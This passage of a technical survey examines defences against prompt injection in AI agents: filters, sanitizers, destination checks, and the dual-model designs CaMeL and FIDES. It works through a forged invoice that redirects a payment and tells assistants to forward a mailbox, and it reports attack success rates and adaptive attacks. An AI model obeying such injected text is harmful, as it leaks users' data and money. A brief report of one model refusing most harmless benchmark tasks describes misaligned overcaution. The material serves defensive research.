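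The choice of attacker also changed which model looked safest. Opus 5 resisted the older version of Shade much better than Fable 5.1 did, but resisted the stronger version much worse. An unrelated safeguard partly explains this. When a request to Fable 5.1 looks like it might involve hacking, a classifier passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, the classifier passed on about 64% of the requests. All the successful attacks were on Opus 4.8, and none were among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. That is encouraging, but those requests may have been easier to resist, because the classifier had already removed the ones that looked like hacking.

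Anthropic considers the stronger Shade test much harsher than real conditions, because the attacker practised on the test's own scenarios, whereas a real attacker doesn't know the target's setup and risks detection with each attempt. But the test is mild in another respect, because Gray Swan trained the older version of Shade against earlier Claude models and ran it against the new ones without letting it adapt. A patient attacker with access to the current model might do better.

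Results also depended on what the agent was doing. In the fixed test, most successful attacks came when the agent operated a computer through its screen (4.1% after 15 attempts, against 0.3% in coding). With Shade, computer use was the safer setting, with only two of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeding. A developer who looked only at the fixed test might have added extra protection to the wrong setting.

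Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 as a browser agent in 110 scenarios, with ten attempts at each, using attacks written against an earlier model. Without safeguards, 2.64% of attempts succeeded. With probes and a second classifier that blocks dangerous actions, none did. Because the test covered only 110 scenarios, this result is still statistically compatible with a weakness in up to about 2.7% of similar ones.

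Models have become harder to attack with known methods. In early 2026, according to the technology news site VentureBeat, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 while it operated a computer through the screen succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. For the later Opus 5, attack success rates in coding range from 2.68% to 90.93% depending on the attacker, so one attacker's failure is weak evidence that another will fail.

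Even the fixed test changes over time. The Decoder, another technology news site, reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts, compared with 4.8% in the September card. Between the two, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its reported results, which probably explains much of the increase. Three weeks after the September card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described that model as similar to Opus 5 or better on every injection test. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor to Fable 5.1.

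Comparisons between companies are less certain. On the fixed test, Anthropic reports an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts for the best competing model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others. Gray Swan ran the test, but Anthropic chose what to publish, and the models may have had different safeguards. OpenAI reports a robustness score, for which higher is better. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) covers its October result. If the score is the share of attacks the model resisted, about 2.9% succeeded. The two companies' figures can't be ranked without knowing that the attacks were equally hard. OpenAI also describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

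### How exposure adds up

A small chance of failure matters more when an agent reads a lot. Suppose that every page carries the same independent chance $p$ of a successful injection. The chance of at least one success after $n$ pages is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

| Pages read | $p$ = 0.1% | $p$ = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 500 | 39% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |

On these assumptions, reading 500 pages instead of 1,000 lowers an agent's risk from 63% to 39%. Cutting the chance per page to a tenth lowers the risk at 1,000 pages to 9.5%.

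The chance per page, $p$, is the share of pages that contain an injection multiplied by the share of those injections that work. System cards measure only the second factor. With the 0.1% success rate for Fable 5.1 in the fixed test, $p$ would be 0.1% only if every page contained an attack. Against an attacker as effective as the stronger version of Shade, $p$ would reach 0.1% if about one page in 570 were malicious.

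The weakest assumption is that attacks are independent. Repeated attempts at the same target tend to succeed or fail together, as older results show. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that model's failure rate as 4.7% after one strong attack, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have been about 38% after ten and 99% after 100. Some situations seem to have been much easier to attack than others.

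Suppose that one task in ten has a 1% chance of a successful injection per page, and that the other nine are completely safe. The average is still 0.1% per page. But after 1,000 pages, attackers have succeeded in nearly all of the vulnerable tasks and none of the others, so the overall rate is about 10%, not the 63% given by the formula. In this case the formula greatly overstates the average risk but understates the risk to users with vulnerable tasks.

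Attackers also choose where to put their text. Someone who wants to reach agents that compare plumbers will write a page that ranks near the top of a search for plumbers. The first page the agent opens may be riskier than the next hundred combined, so cutting the agent's reading from 1,000 pages to the top ten may remove very little of the risk. Excluding pages that strangers can edit would lower the share of pages with an injection, which helps even if the agent reads just as many pages.

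Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same e-mail to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it. If the 1,000 users each faced an independent 0.1% risk, we would expect about one successful attack. If all the agents share one weakness, the expected number may be the same, but there would be a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 fail at once.

### Relevant text and trustworthy text

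The page filter that Kerboua and colleagues tested stopped most attacks because the malicious lines seemed irrelevant to the task. An attacker who knows or can guess the task can write a line that seems relevant.

Weng and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to pay the latest electricity bill. The agent must read the bill to learn the amount and the account. An attacker adds a note to the bill saying that the same amount is also due to a second account as a service charge. Because the note concerns the right bill, day and kind of payment, a filter that removes irrelevant text would probably keep it.

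Write $\text{rel}(z, u)$ for the score that a filter gives a piece of text $z$ for its relevance to the user's request $u$, and suppose that the filter keeps whatever scores at least $\tau$. The attacker has to find an injected text $z$ such that

$$\text{rel}(z,u) \ge \tau \quad\text{and}\quad \pi(u,\ o \oplus z) \not\equiv \pi(u,\ o).$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's choice of action, $o$ is the honest observation, and $o \oplus z$ is the same observation with the attacker's text added. The second condition means that the text changes the agent's action in a way that matters. The first condition makes the attacker's work harder, because a generic order to ignore earlier instructions may no longer get through, but it does not restrict who wrote the text.

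Relevance and trustworthiness are separate properties. An agent paying a bill has to read the bill, even though it comes from outside, but doesn't need a newsletter from the user's employer, which may be trustworthy. Removing the newsletter may improve accuracy, since the model has less to confuse with the bill, but it doesn't protect against the injected note. A program that limits untrusted text needs a record of where each piece came from, because the model can't reliably infer this from the words. An attacker can write that the user has already approved the payment, for instance, and the sentence will look the same as a true one.

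Limiting the agent's tools does not fully solve this problem either, because the attacker may need only the tool that the user's task requires, such as the one for sending money in the electricity example. An injection can also change only one detail of a tool call, such as the account number, or add a made-up condition that makes the agent follow the wrong branch of its task.

Weng and colleagues measured such attacks with AgentLure, a set of 320 cases in which the user's request leaves something open and the injected text fits the surrounding material. Without a defence, 28.8% of the attacks succeeded. Their own defence lets the agent read everything, traces each proposed action back to the text that supports it, and blocks the action if the support depends on a suspicious passage. It reduced the success rate to 3.8% and used about a quarter more tokens. With the defence in place, the agent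 completed 87.5% of tasks when no attack was present. The result suggests that checking where an action came from can stop attacks when relevance doesn't help detect them, though the researchers designed both the test and the defence.

Trimming an agent's inputs for accuracy is therefore not enough to defend against injection. It may stop attackers who send the same crude text to everyone, and it leaves fewer places to put an attack. But it may slightly help an attacker who writes for a particular task, because the agent sees less legitimate text alongside the injected line.

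### Volume as an attack

The attacks described so far need only a sentence or two. In 2024, Anthropic's *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, by Anil, Durmus and colleagues, showed that an attack can also work through the sheer quantity of text. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its training taught it to refuse, and it is usually written by the user, not a third party. The paper's method fills a long prompt with invented examples of an assistant complying with improper requests, then adds a real request.

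A handful of examples had little effect, but models of the time often complied when given hundreds. The effect grew with the number of examples following a power law, and the same pattern appeared when models learned harmless tasks from examples in the prompt. This suggests that the attack used the same ability to learn from examples that makes long prompts useful. The attack became practical only because developers had greatly enlarged context windows.

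A shorter context window would have prevented the attack, but it would also have stopped other users from giving the model long inputs. Training the model further to refuse only raised the number of examples an attacker needed. Screening and altering the prompt before it reached the model worked better, lowering the attack success rate from 61% to 2% in one test. These figures come from models that are now obsolete.

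To take over an agent this way, an outsider would have to get a similar amount of text into one tool result or spread it over several. Capping the length of each result would make that harder. The 10,000-character limit that Su and colleagues used would cut off most of a text that depends on hundreds of examples.

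## Cleaning tool results before the agent reads them

A cap on length can stop an attack that needs hundreds of examples, but most injections are only a sentence or two long. To stop those, a program can put a filter between the tool and the agent. With $u$ for the user's request and $o$ for the observation a tool returns, the agent receives

$$\tilde o = F(u, o)$$

and never reads $o$ itself. Masking removes a result after the agent has used it, whereas this filter acts first. The crudest filters count characters and ignore $u$. More selective ones ask a language model to judge the text against the user's request, so a model still reads what the attacker wrote.

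### One poisoned e-mail

Suppose the user asks the e-mail assistant to pay the plumber's latest invoice. A forger has copied a real invoice, added two lines, and sent it from an address that resembles the plumber's. The body is 600 characters long and contains:

- the amount due, $240;
- the plumber's own request to quote reference 1047 with the payment;
- a false note that the plumber's account number is now 5521;
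- an order to AI assistants to forward the whole mailbox to another address.

The table shows what four kinds of filter would probably leave.

| Filter | Amount | Reference request | False account | Order to forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the result at 10,000 characters | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Keep only the sender and date fields | Lost | Lost | Gone | Gone |
| Extract the amount and account number | Stays | Lost | Stays | Gone |
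| Have a model delete suspicious instructions | Stays | Probably stays | Probably stays | Probably gone |

The size limit does nothing here because the whole e-mail fits within it. A 300-character limit might remove the forger's lines, but if the forger put them first, the limit would remove the amount instead.

Keeping named fields works better when a tool returns a record and the task needs only a short part of it. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that needs someone's e-mail address from a contact tool that also returns a phone number, a postal address, a description and comments. A program that passes on only the e-mail address removes any injection in the comments without having to recognise it. But the developer has to know which fields each task needs, and nearly everything useful in an e-mail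 is in one field, the body.

### Extracting the value the task needs

Yu and colleagues use a language model to select which data to keep from each tool result. Before the call, the program prompts the model to specify the data it expects, their format, and the limits on their values. An age, for example, should be a number between 0 and 120. After the call, the model extracts only the data that fit this description. If it expects an amount and an account number, it should leave out an order to forward a mailbox.

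Some tasks, such as summarising an e-mail, need the whole text. For these, a second step called CheckTool shows the text to a model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, the program prompts the model to delete the words that triggered the call.

The researchers tested both steps on AgentDojo with three open models and three non-adaptive attacks. The table shows, in per cent, utility without attack and the attack success rate under the strongest attack, a message disguised as important instructions.

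| Model | Utility: no defence | Utility: extraction only | Utility: extraction and CheckTool | Attack success: no defence → both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.9 | 54.6 | 48.5 | 26.5 → 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70b | 49.5 | 38.1 | 28.9 | 22.2 → 0.0 |
| Qwen3-32b | 83.5 | 63.9 | 45.4 | 29.8 → 0.1 |

The attacks almost stopped working, but Qwen3 also lost nearly half of the tasks it could complete before. The paper calls this utility competitive and prefers to count successful attacks per 100 completed tasks. That measure hides the loss, because an agent that completed only one task and never obeyed an attacker would get a perfect score. Extraction alone looks like a better compromise. Its attack success rate, averaged over runs with and without attacks, was between 0.8% and 1.7%. CheckTool often mistook ordinary data for a trigger and deleted information the agent needed, especially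 with Qwen3.

The extracting model also needs enough context to choose well. When the researchers gave it the full conversation as well as the tool result, Qwen3's utility rose from 63.9% to 72.2%, but Llama's fell from 38.1% to 25.8%. The extra text may confuse a weaker model more easily, as in the tests of pruned web pages.

The false account number passes through extraction because it has the right format and is the kind of value the program requested. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Their tests mostly cover attacks that call an unauthorised tool, so the near-zero rates provide little evidence about swapped values.

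### Having a model delete instructions

A sanitizer tries to remove the attack from a tool result and keep everything else. The best-known test is in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, October 2025), which likens the sanitizer to a network firewall. The paper's sanitizer is an ordinary language model with a short prompt. It receives the user's request and the tool's output, and the prompt instructs it to remove any injection that asks for something unrelated to the request. It returns the cleaned result in the original format, with a brief explanation of what it removed.

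The researchers corrected several faults in AgentDojo and ran GPT-4o on the revised version. The attack was a fixed message that included details such as the user's name to look legitimate. The figures are percentages.

| Defence | Utility, no attack | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 72.2 | 34.3 |
| Repeat the user's request after each tool result | 82.8 | 79.9 | 22.4 |
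| Detector trained to spot injections | 41.1 | 39.7 | 15.5 |
| Sanitizer | 67.1 | 72.6 | 0.01 |

The sanitizer stopped nearly every attack but lowered utility by about 15 points when there was no attack. Repeating the request did not lower utility, but more than a fifth of the attacks still succeeded. The loss of utility from sanitizing also depended on the agent's model. It was about 10 points for Llama 3.3 70B and zero for Qwen3 32B. The attack success rate was at most 0.1% for both.

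It's less clear why utility fell. The researchers found nine tasks that the sanitizer made consistently worse, and blamed seven on mistakes by the agent and two on the sanitizer deleting text the agent needed. Those two deletions are hard to reconcile with the paper's report of no false positives. Because it rewrites every result, the system also produced 2.7 times as many output tokens as an agent with no defence.

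Other teams have trained models to clean tool results. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that reads the user's request along with the tool result. Injections are commands, but a filter that deleted every command would also remove harmless ones that a task may depend on, such as the week's to-dos listed in an AgentDojo e-mail. The team trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on about 19,000 ordinary exercises. They inserted an instruction from one exercise into the text of another and taught the model to return the original text.

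Early versions sometimes deleted the injection and then invented an ending for the text, or repeated it without stopping. The team corrected this with further training, but the problem shows that a sanitizer that writes text can add errors. Rewriting could also break the format of a structured record, so the program cleans each field separately and reassembles the record. With GPT-4o as the agent, the highest success rate among four fixed attacks on AgentDojo fell from 42.5% to 1.2%, and utility stayed within one or two points.

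*CommandSans* (2025) presents a filter that labels individual tokens and deletes those belonging to instructions addressed to an AI system, whether or not the instructions are malicious. The filter cut attack success on AgentDojo from 34% to 3% without reducing utility. In the invoice, such a filter should delete the order to forward the mailbox and keep the reference request, which addresses a human customer. It would probably also keep the false account number, because "our account number is now 5521" is phrased as a fact.

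### The sanitizer reads the attack too

An attacker who knows about a sanitizer can write text to mislead it. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo's Slack tasks with attacks in three stages, moving to the next stage only when the previous one failed. The first stage used the benchmark's fixed attack, and the second used seven templates that disguised the injection as trusted metadata, sometimes beside an obvious decoy for the filter to remove. In the third stage, the only adaptive one, a language model that knew the defence revised the injection up to ten times using feedback.

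| Filter | Stage 1 | Added by stage 2 | Added by stage 3 | Total attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8.0 | 64.0 | 3.5 | 75.5 |
| Sanitizer | 0.0 | 12.5 | 17.5 | 30.0 |

PromptArmor asks a model to identify the injection and then deletes the matching text. The researchers suggest their sanitizer did better because it rewrites the whole result and must explain each removal. Still, a defence that never failed under the usual attack failed in almost a third of cases against a more determined attacker. Wang and colleagues did not test attacks refined by optimisation, and they say the strongest of these can break every existing defence.

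Bhagwatkar and colleagues conclude that the popular benchmarks are too weak to support strong claims about security, because one short prompt defeated most of the attacks in them. They also found scoring errors. Some of AgentDojo's injections overwrote the items and amounts on a bill the agent had to pay, which made the task impossible whether or not the agent obeyed the attacker. Some checks required exactly one new message in an inbox and failed an agent that had sent the right message plus another. Correcting the errors raised GPT-4o's utility under attack, with no defence, from 60.9% to 72.2%.

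The faults in a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, were worse. It added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection and counted any use of them as a successful attack. When the researchers let the agent choose its own tools, attack success fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. A third benchmark, InjecAgent, doesn't measure utility.

This criticism applies to the study's abstract, which claims "perfect security" on four benchmarks. With the sanitizer in place, 16.3% of attacks succeeded on the original Agent Security Bench. The researchers attribute these successes to attack tools that did harmless things or returned harmless-looking text. The 30% result is better evidence of what the sanitizer can withstand.

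### Checking where an action goes

A sanitizer is unlikely to catch a false account number that looks like any other fact, but the program can check the number when the agent tries to use it. *SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, November 2026) combines this check with a sanitizer. It relies on tools returning some information in typed fields, which have a declared meaning such as "sender" or "recipient", and the rest as free text. An attacker can usually write anything in the body of an e-mail but has less control over the recipient recorded for a past payment.

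The program collects the identities in typed fields before it turns the result into text for the model. It adds them only from tools that read data, so an action by the agent can't add a new identity. Leaving aside some special rules, it then allows a call $c$ if every destination $x$ in the call satisfies

$$x \in T \quad\text{or}\quad (x \in I \ \text{ and } \ x \notin W).$$

Here $T$ is the user's request, $I$ is the set of typed identities, and $W$ is the free text in tool results. Account 5521 appears only in the body of the forged invoice, so the program refuses the payment no matter how convincing the note is. If the user's transaction history lists the plumber's real account as a recipient, and no free text repeats it, the agent can pay that account.

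The rule also blocks some legitimate work, such as sending a report to an address in the meeting notes. A language model therefore reviews certain refusals, but never when the destination was in text that the sanitizer removed. This restriction matters because the reviewing model can mistake an attack for what the user requested. In a test without the sanitizer, it approved a transfer to the attacker's account because the user had asked to pay a bill.

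SPILLWAY's sanitizer uses fixed rules instead of a model. It removes forged conversation markers, instructions to the agent, and claims that a payee's account has changed. The table shows how often an attack on AgentDojo sent something to a destination the user had not named. A range gives the lowest and highest rates across groups of tasks.

| Attack | Model | Cases | No defence (%) | SPILLWAY (%) |
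|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's standard message | Three models | 2,847 | 30.5 | 0 |
| ChatInject: forged conversation markers | Qwen3 8B | 665 | 24.5–64.8 | 0 |
| AutoDojo: text optimised against another defence | GPT-4o-mini | 389 | 32.9–57.1 | 0 |
| PISmith: text from a trained attacker | GPT-4o-mini | 949 | 56.8 | 0.6 |

Averaged across GPT-4o-mini and two Qwen3 models, SPILLWAY raised utility under the standard attack from 41.7% to 47.4% and lowered utility without an attack only from 54.0% to 52.2%.

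None of these attacks was adapted to SPILLWAY. AutoDojo's texts were optimised against Progent, a defence that restricts tool access, and PISmith's were replayed without feedback from SPILLWAY. The sanitizer's rules also list the tags used in AgentDojo's standard message, which makes its success on that message less impressive. However, the destination check stopped all of those attacks on Qwen3 8B without the sanitizer, so the main result doesn't depend on those rules.

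The check covers only destinations. It doesn't prevent an agent from sending private data to the real plumber or repeating a false claim in a summary. It also treats the sender field as trusted, though an attacker can fill that field by sending an e-mail. If the forged invoice asked the assistant to forward the mailbox to its sender, the destination could pass the lookup, and the user would have to rely on the sanitizer and the other rules. Lim and colleagues tried a version of this attack in 126 cases, but only one succeeded against the undefended agent. SPILLWAY blocked that one, but a single case is too little evidence to show whether it reliably stops the attack.

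### Instructions the agent needs

Most tests of the filters so far have used tasks where outside text contains few of the useful instructions that real websites give, such as to log in or to enter a code sent by e-mail. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) built 60 tasks in shopping, software management and daily life that an agent can complete only by following at least one such instruction. They tested three detectors, which label a tool result as safe or as an injection. The table gives GPT-4o's results in per cent under one fixed attack.

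| Detector | Utility, no attack | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 55.5 | 37.8 |
| ProtectAI | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| PIGuard | 10.0 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| PromptGuard2 | 60.0 | 20.8 | 27.2 |

ProtectAI and PIGuard couldn't distinguish helpful instructions from attacks, so the agent could do almost nothing. PromptGuard2 left helpful instructions alone, but when it found an injection, it discarded the entire tool result, including the information the agent needed. It also missed many attacks.

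A sanitizer that deletes a single sentence should do less damage, but Li and colleagues did not test one. They point out that the same instruction may deserve trust in a website's own menu but not in a customer review, so a sanitizer would need to know where on the page each sentence came from. SPILLWAY completed 44.8% of these tasks under attack with GPT-4o-mini, without sending anything to an attacker. This required its developers to declare what each tool does and write rules for steps such as setting up an account.

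AgentSentry, a defence built by Zhang and colleagues, checks whether a tool result is influencing the agent's actions before cleaning it. When the agent proposes an action, the program reruns that step with a cleaned copy of the tool result and everything else unchanged. If the agent still proposes the same action, the suspicious text probably didn't cause it. If the action changes, the program cleans the result and lets the agent revise its plan. In tests on AgentDojo, three families of attack all failed against three models. Utility under attack averaged 76.1%, and the program raised false alarms in 2% to 5% of clean runs.

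This comparison shows which text influenced an action but not whether the influence was legitimate. For example, a login page's request for a code also changes what the agent does next. The program still has to decide whether the user's request supports that step, and a low false-alarm rate on AgentDojo is weak evidence that it would decide well on tasks like those in *AgentDyn*.

### Harmful text in long inputs

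A filter that uses a language model can also miss an attack because the input is long. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, August 2026) tested 15 guard models, which label text as safe or unsafe. It hid a short unsafe passage in harmless Wikipedia text and increased the total length from about 250 words to 32,000. On average, the models caught 76% of the unsafe passages at the shortest length and 25% at the longest. WildGuard fell from 86% to nearly zero, while the best model, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, fell from 84% to 69%.

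The researchers also filled the long inputs with copies of the unsafe passage to separate the effect of length from that of dilution. Detection fell only from 85% to 68%, so most of the original loss came from the harmless text around the passage. In another test with six of the models, showing a model only the unsafe passage raised detection from 47.8% to 70.2%, while showing it an equal amount of random surrounding text lowered detection to 24.0%. Shortening the input therefore helped only when it kept the unsafe passage. Similarly, shortening helped the models in Arjmandi's tests only when it removed distractors.

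These guard models screen for harmful content in general, and the study did not test sanitizers. But a sanitizer also has to detect a few hostile words in a long text, so the same dilution could affect it. If it does, an attacker could hide an injection by adding harmless paragraphs, and a size limit would make that harder.

The obvious remedy is to check the input in pieces. Chen and colleagues split it into segments of 64 to 512 words and flagged the whole input if the model flagged any segment. With six guard models, a score that penalizes both missed passages and false alarms rose from 40.2 to 79.4 at the longest length. On many-shot jailbreaks, the average detection rate rose from 74% to 100%. Models that already did well on long inputs gained little or nothing.

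Checking a document in segments gives a filter more chances to raise a false alarm. A 32,768-word document has 128 segments of 256 words, so a filter that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless segments, with independent errors, would flag 72% of harmless documents. A sanitizer should therefore delete only the flagged segments, which would remove about one segment per harmless document on average, though that segment might contain information the agent needs, such as the amount due on an invoice.

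An attacker can also split an instruction across segments. One paragraph might define "our usual contact" as the attacker's address, and another, a thousand words later, might ask the reader to copy in the usual contact. Each paragraph looks harmless alone, and while overlapping segments would catch a sentence cut in half by a boundary, they would not catch two sentences this far apart.

Time and compute limit how many times a program can go over the same text. *PISanitizer* (2025), which describes a sanitizer for long inputs, requires cleaning to be efficient compared with producing the final answer. A sanitizer that writes out a cleaned copy of a 30,000-word document may produce far more text than the agent's answer contains. For documents this long, marking words for deletion is likely to be more practical than rewriting.

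## Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

A sanitizer can only remove attacks that it recognises. A developer can instead assume that any outside text may contain an attack, and never show that text to a model that can act. One model plans the task and calls the tools, while a second model without tools reads the outside text.

### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023) proposed this design in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* as one developers could build safely even if nobody found a way to make language models resist injection. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can call tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and can't call any. An ordinary program called the controller sits between them, runs the tools and stores the results.

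Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest e-mail. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the message and store it as `VAR1`, then to have the quarantined model summarise `VAR1`. The controller gives the quarantined model the actual text and stores the summary as `VAR2`. Finally, the privileged model tells the controller to show the user `VAR2`. The privileged model never sees the e-mail's text, so an instruction in the e-mail to delete the mailbox reaches only the quarantined model, which can't delete anything.

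Willison allows one exception, for when the quarantined model has to pick from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of them and pass it to the model that acts. Free-form answers have to stay in a variable, because a hijacked quarantined model could write a new injection into them.

He also called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming error that leaks text to the privileged model undoes the protection. A poisoned summary might also trick the user into pasting a scrambled string into a website by promising a funny picture, when the string contains the user's private data.

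*CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that isolation alone may also not stop an attacker from changing the data that goes into a correctly chosen tool call. For example, if the quarantined model takes an account number from a forged invoice, the privileged model will send the payment to whatever number the variable holds.

### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, addresses that gap with a system called CaMeL. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress". CaMeL handles a request in four steps:

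1. A planner reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted version of Python. It has seen no outside text at this point.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. When the program needs a value from untrusted text, a quarantined reader extracts it in the form the program specifies.
3. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
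4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the arguments and their labels and decides whether the call may go ahead.

CaMeL's planner reads only the system's instructions $s$ and the user's request $u$, so no observation can add a call to the plan. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. Untrusted data may still determine which branch of the program runs, but the planner wrote every branch. The guarantee assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so it does not protect against a malicious tool whose description contains the injection.

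### One invoice through CaMeL

Take the forged invoice that contained the real amount, a false account number (5521) and an order to forward the mailbox. The user asks the assistant to pay the plumber's latest invoice, and the planner might write:

```python
email = latest_email(sender="plumber")
bill = reader("Find the amount due and the account number", email)
send_money(account=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)
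```

The order to forward the mailbox has no effect, because the reader has no tools and the program contains no forwarding call. The false account number gets through, as it did with extraction, but the interpreter has labelled it as coming from an e-mail. If the operator's policy requires the destination of a payment to come from the user or the user's payment history, the check fails, and the interpreter can block the payment or ask the user to confirm it, as TechSpot describes. But Willison predicted in 2023 that people who have to approve everything will learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, which would make confirmation a weaker safeguard.

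A better plan would take the account number from the last payment to the plumber, and only the amount from the e-mail. The forger could no longer redirect the money, but could still change 240 dollars to 2,400 unless another policy limited the amount. The plan protects the choice of tools automatically, but protecting the data depends on the policies someone writes for each tool.

The plumber's real request to quote reference 1047 is also lost, because the planner didn't know that the invoice would contain one.

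### CaMeL with newer models

According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, CaMeL was much more secure on AgentDojo than filtering the agent's tools, marking untrusted text or restating the user's request, and it reduced utility comparatively little. In their own tests, from October 2026, the loss of utility varied with the model. They divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents, added another agent to delegate the work, and ran each agent under CaMeL. They set no policies, so the only protection came from the fixed plans. Without a defence, the models did about as well on this version as on the original. The table gives percentages, from 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacks per model.

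| Model | Tasks completed: no defence → CaMeL | Attack success: no defence → CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1 → 53.6 | 1.5 → 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6 → 73.2 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 → 38.1 | 36.1 → 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3 → 42.3 | 24.6 → 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8 → 13.4 | 2.1 → 0.0 |

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed about half as many tasks as before, while GPT-5.5's score fell by 13 points. Fable 5's scores are low because it refused 52 of the harmless tasks. It may have associated the benchmark with attacks. On the other 45 tasks, its score fell from 91.1% to 84.4%.

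The researchers conclude that stronger models cope better with the restrictions. A second benchmark, about industrial equipment, supports this less clearly. GPT-5.5 lost only 5 points there, but Fable 5 lost 21, more than the 17 that GPT-4.1 lost.

CaMeL lowered utility for GPT-5.5. It had no measurable security benefit, because none of the attacks worked on the unprotected model either. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this result doesn't mean the model is immune, since stronger, adaptive attacks have succeeded against every frontier model in large-scale tests. The best argument for using CaMeL with a strong model is that the limit on the plan holds whatever text an attacker writes, as long as the interpreter works correctly.

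### Where the separation leaks

All the attacks that still succeeded under CaMeL passed from one agent to another. In a demonstration with GPT-5.2, the user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. One agent fetches the records, which contain an injection. The coordinating agent has them summarised and sends a messaging agent the instruction "Send this summary to Julie via Slack", followed by the summary, which still contains the injection. Each agent follows its own rules, but the messaging agent treats the whole message as a trusted request from its user. Its planner therefore reads the injection and writes a program that also e-mails the applicants' details to an outsider.

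To fix this, the researchers split each message into two parts. The receiving planner sees an instruction that must not depend on any tool output, and everything else is stored in variables the planner can't see. No attack succeeded after this change, but utility fell by another 7 points for GPT-5.5 and 13 for GPT-4.1.

The interpreter also has flaws. Its labels can miss an indirect dependency, according to a criticism by Garby, Gordon and Sands that Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss. Suppose a program sets `approved` to false and changes it to true only if an e-mail contains an approval. If the e-mail doesn't, `approved` may keep its trusted label even though the e-mail determined its value. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to Python, whose exceptions and flexible types make it hard to trace where information goes, and recommends a simpler language designed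 for security.

A request can leak information even when the policy refuses it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a machine-checked analysis of an attacker who can see refused requests. If the attacker can also see the requests' arguments, they can learn about the user's private notes whenever the reader's answer depends on those notes. Showing only the name of the refused tool is harmless.

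### FIDES

CaMeL's planner writes its program once and never sees the results. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system whose planner chooses one step at a time and can see results from trusted sources. FIDES puts a result into a variable only when showing it would make the conversation less trusted. For example, in a list of e-mails, the planner might see the time of each e-mail but only a variable name in place of its message.

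Each label in FIDES records whether the data are trusted and lists the people who may read them. Any mixture that includes untrusted data is untrusted. If Ann, Bob and Cara may read one document and Bob, Cara and Dev may read another, only Bob and Cara may read a summary of both. FIDES applies one or both of two basic policies, depending on the tool. The first allows an action with consequences only if the decision to take it came from a trusted context. The second allows data to go only to people on the data's list of readers.

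The planner can ask a quarantined reader about a hidden variable and store the answer in a new variable. It can also open a variable and read it directly, but this normally makes the conversation untrusted, and FIDES then blocks many later actions. In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES with its policies switched off. Those 21 succeeded because the planner could open untrusted variables and still take any action. With the policies on, no attacks succeeded, excluding a few cases that the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored.

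The next table shows the percentage of tasks completed with OpenAI's o1 model when there was no attack. The last row gives the share of tasks in which the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent reads.

| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no policies | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 |
| Basic agent, with policies | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
| FIDES, with policies | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |
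| Tasks that depend on what the agent reads | 5.0 | 10.0 | 43.8 | 42.9 |

The paper reports that FIDES completes 16% more tasks than a basic planner under the same policies. Its completion rate was 23 percentage points lower than the unprotected agent's, averaged over the four environments, with the largest drops in banking and Slack.

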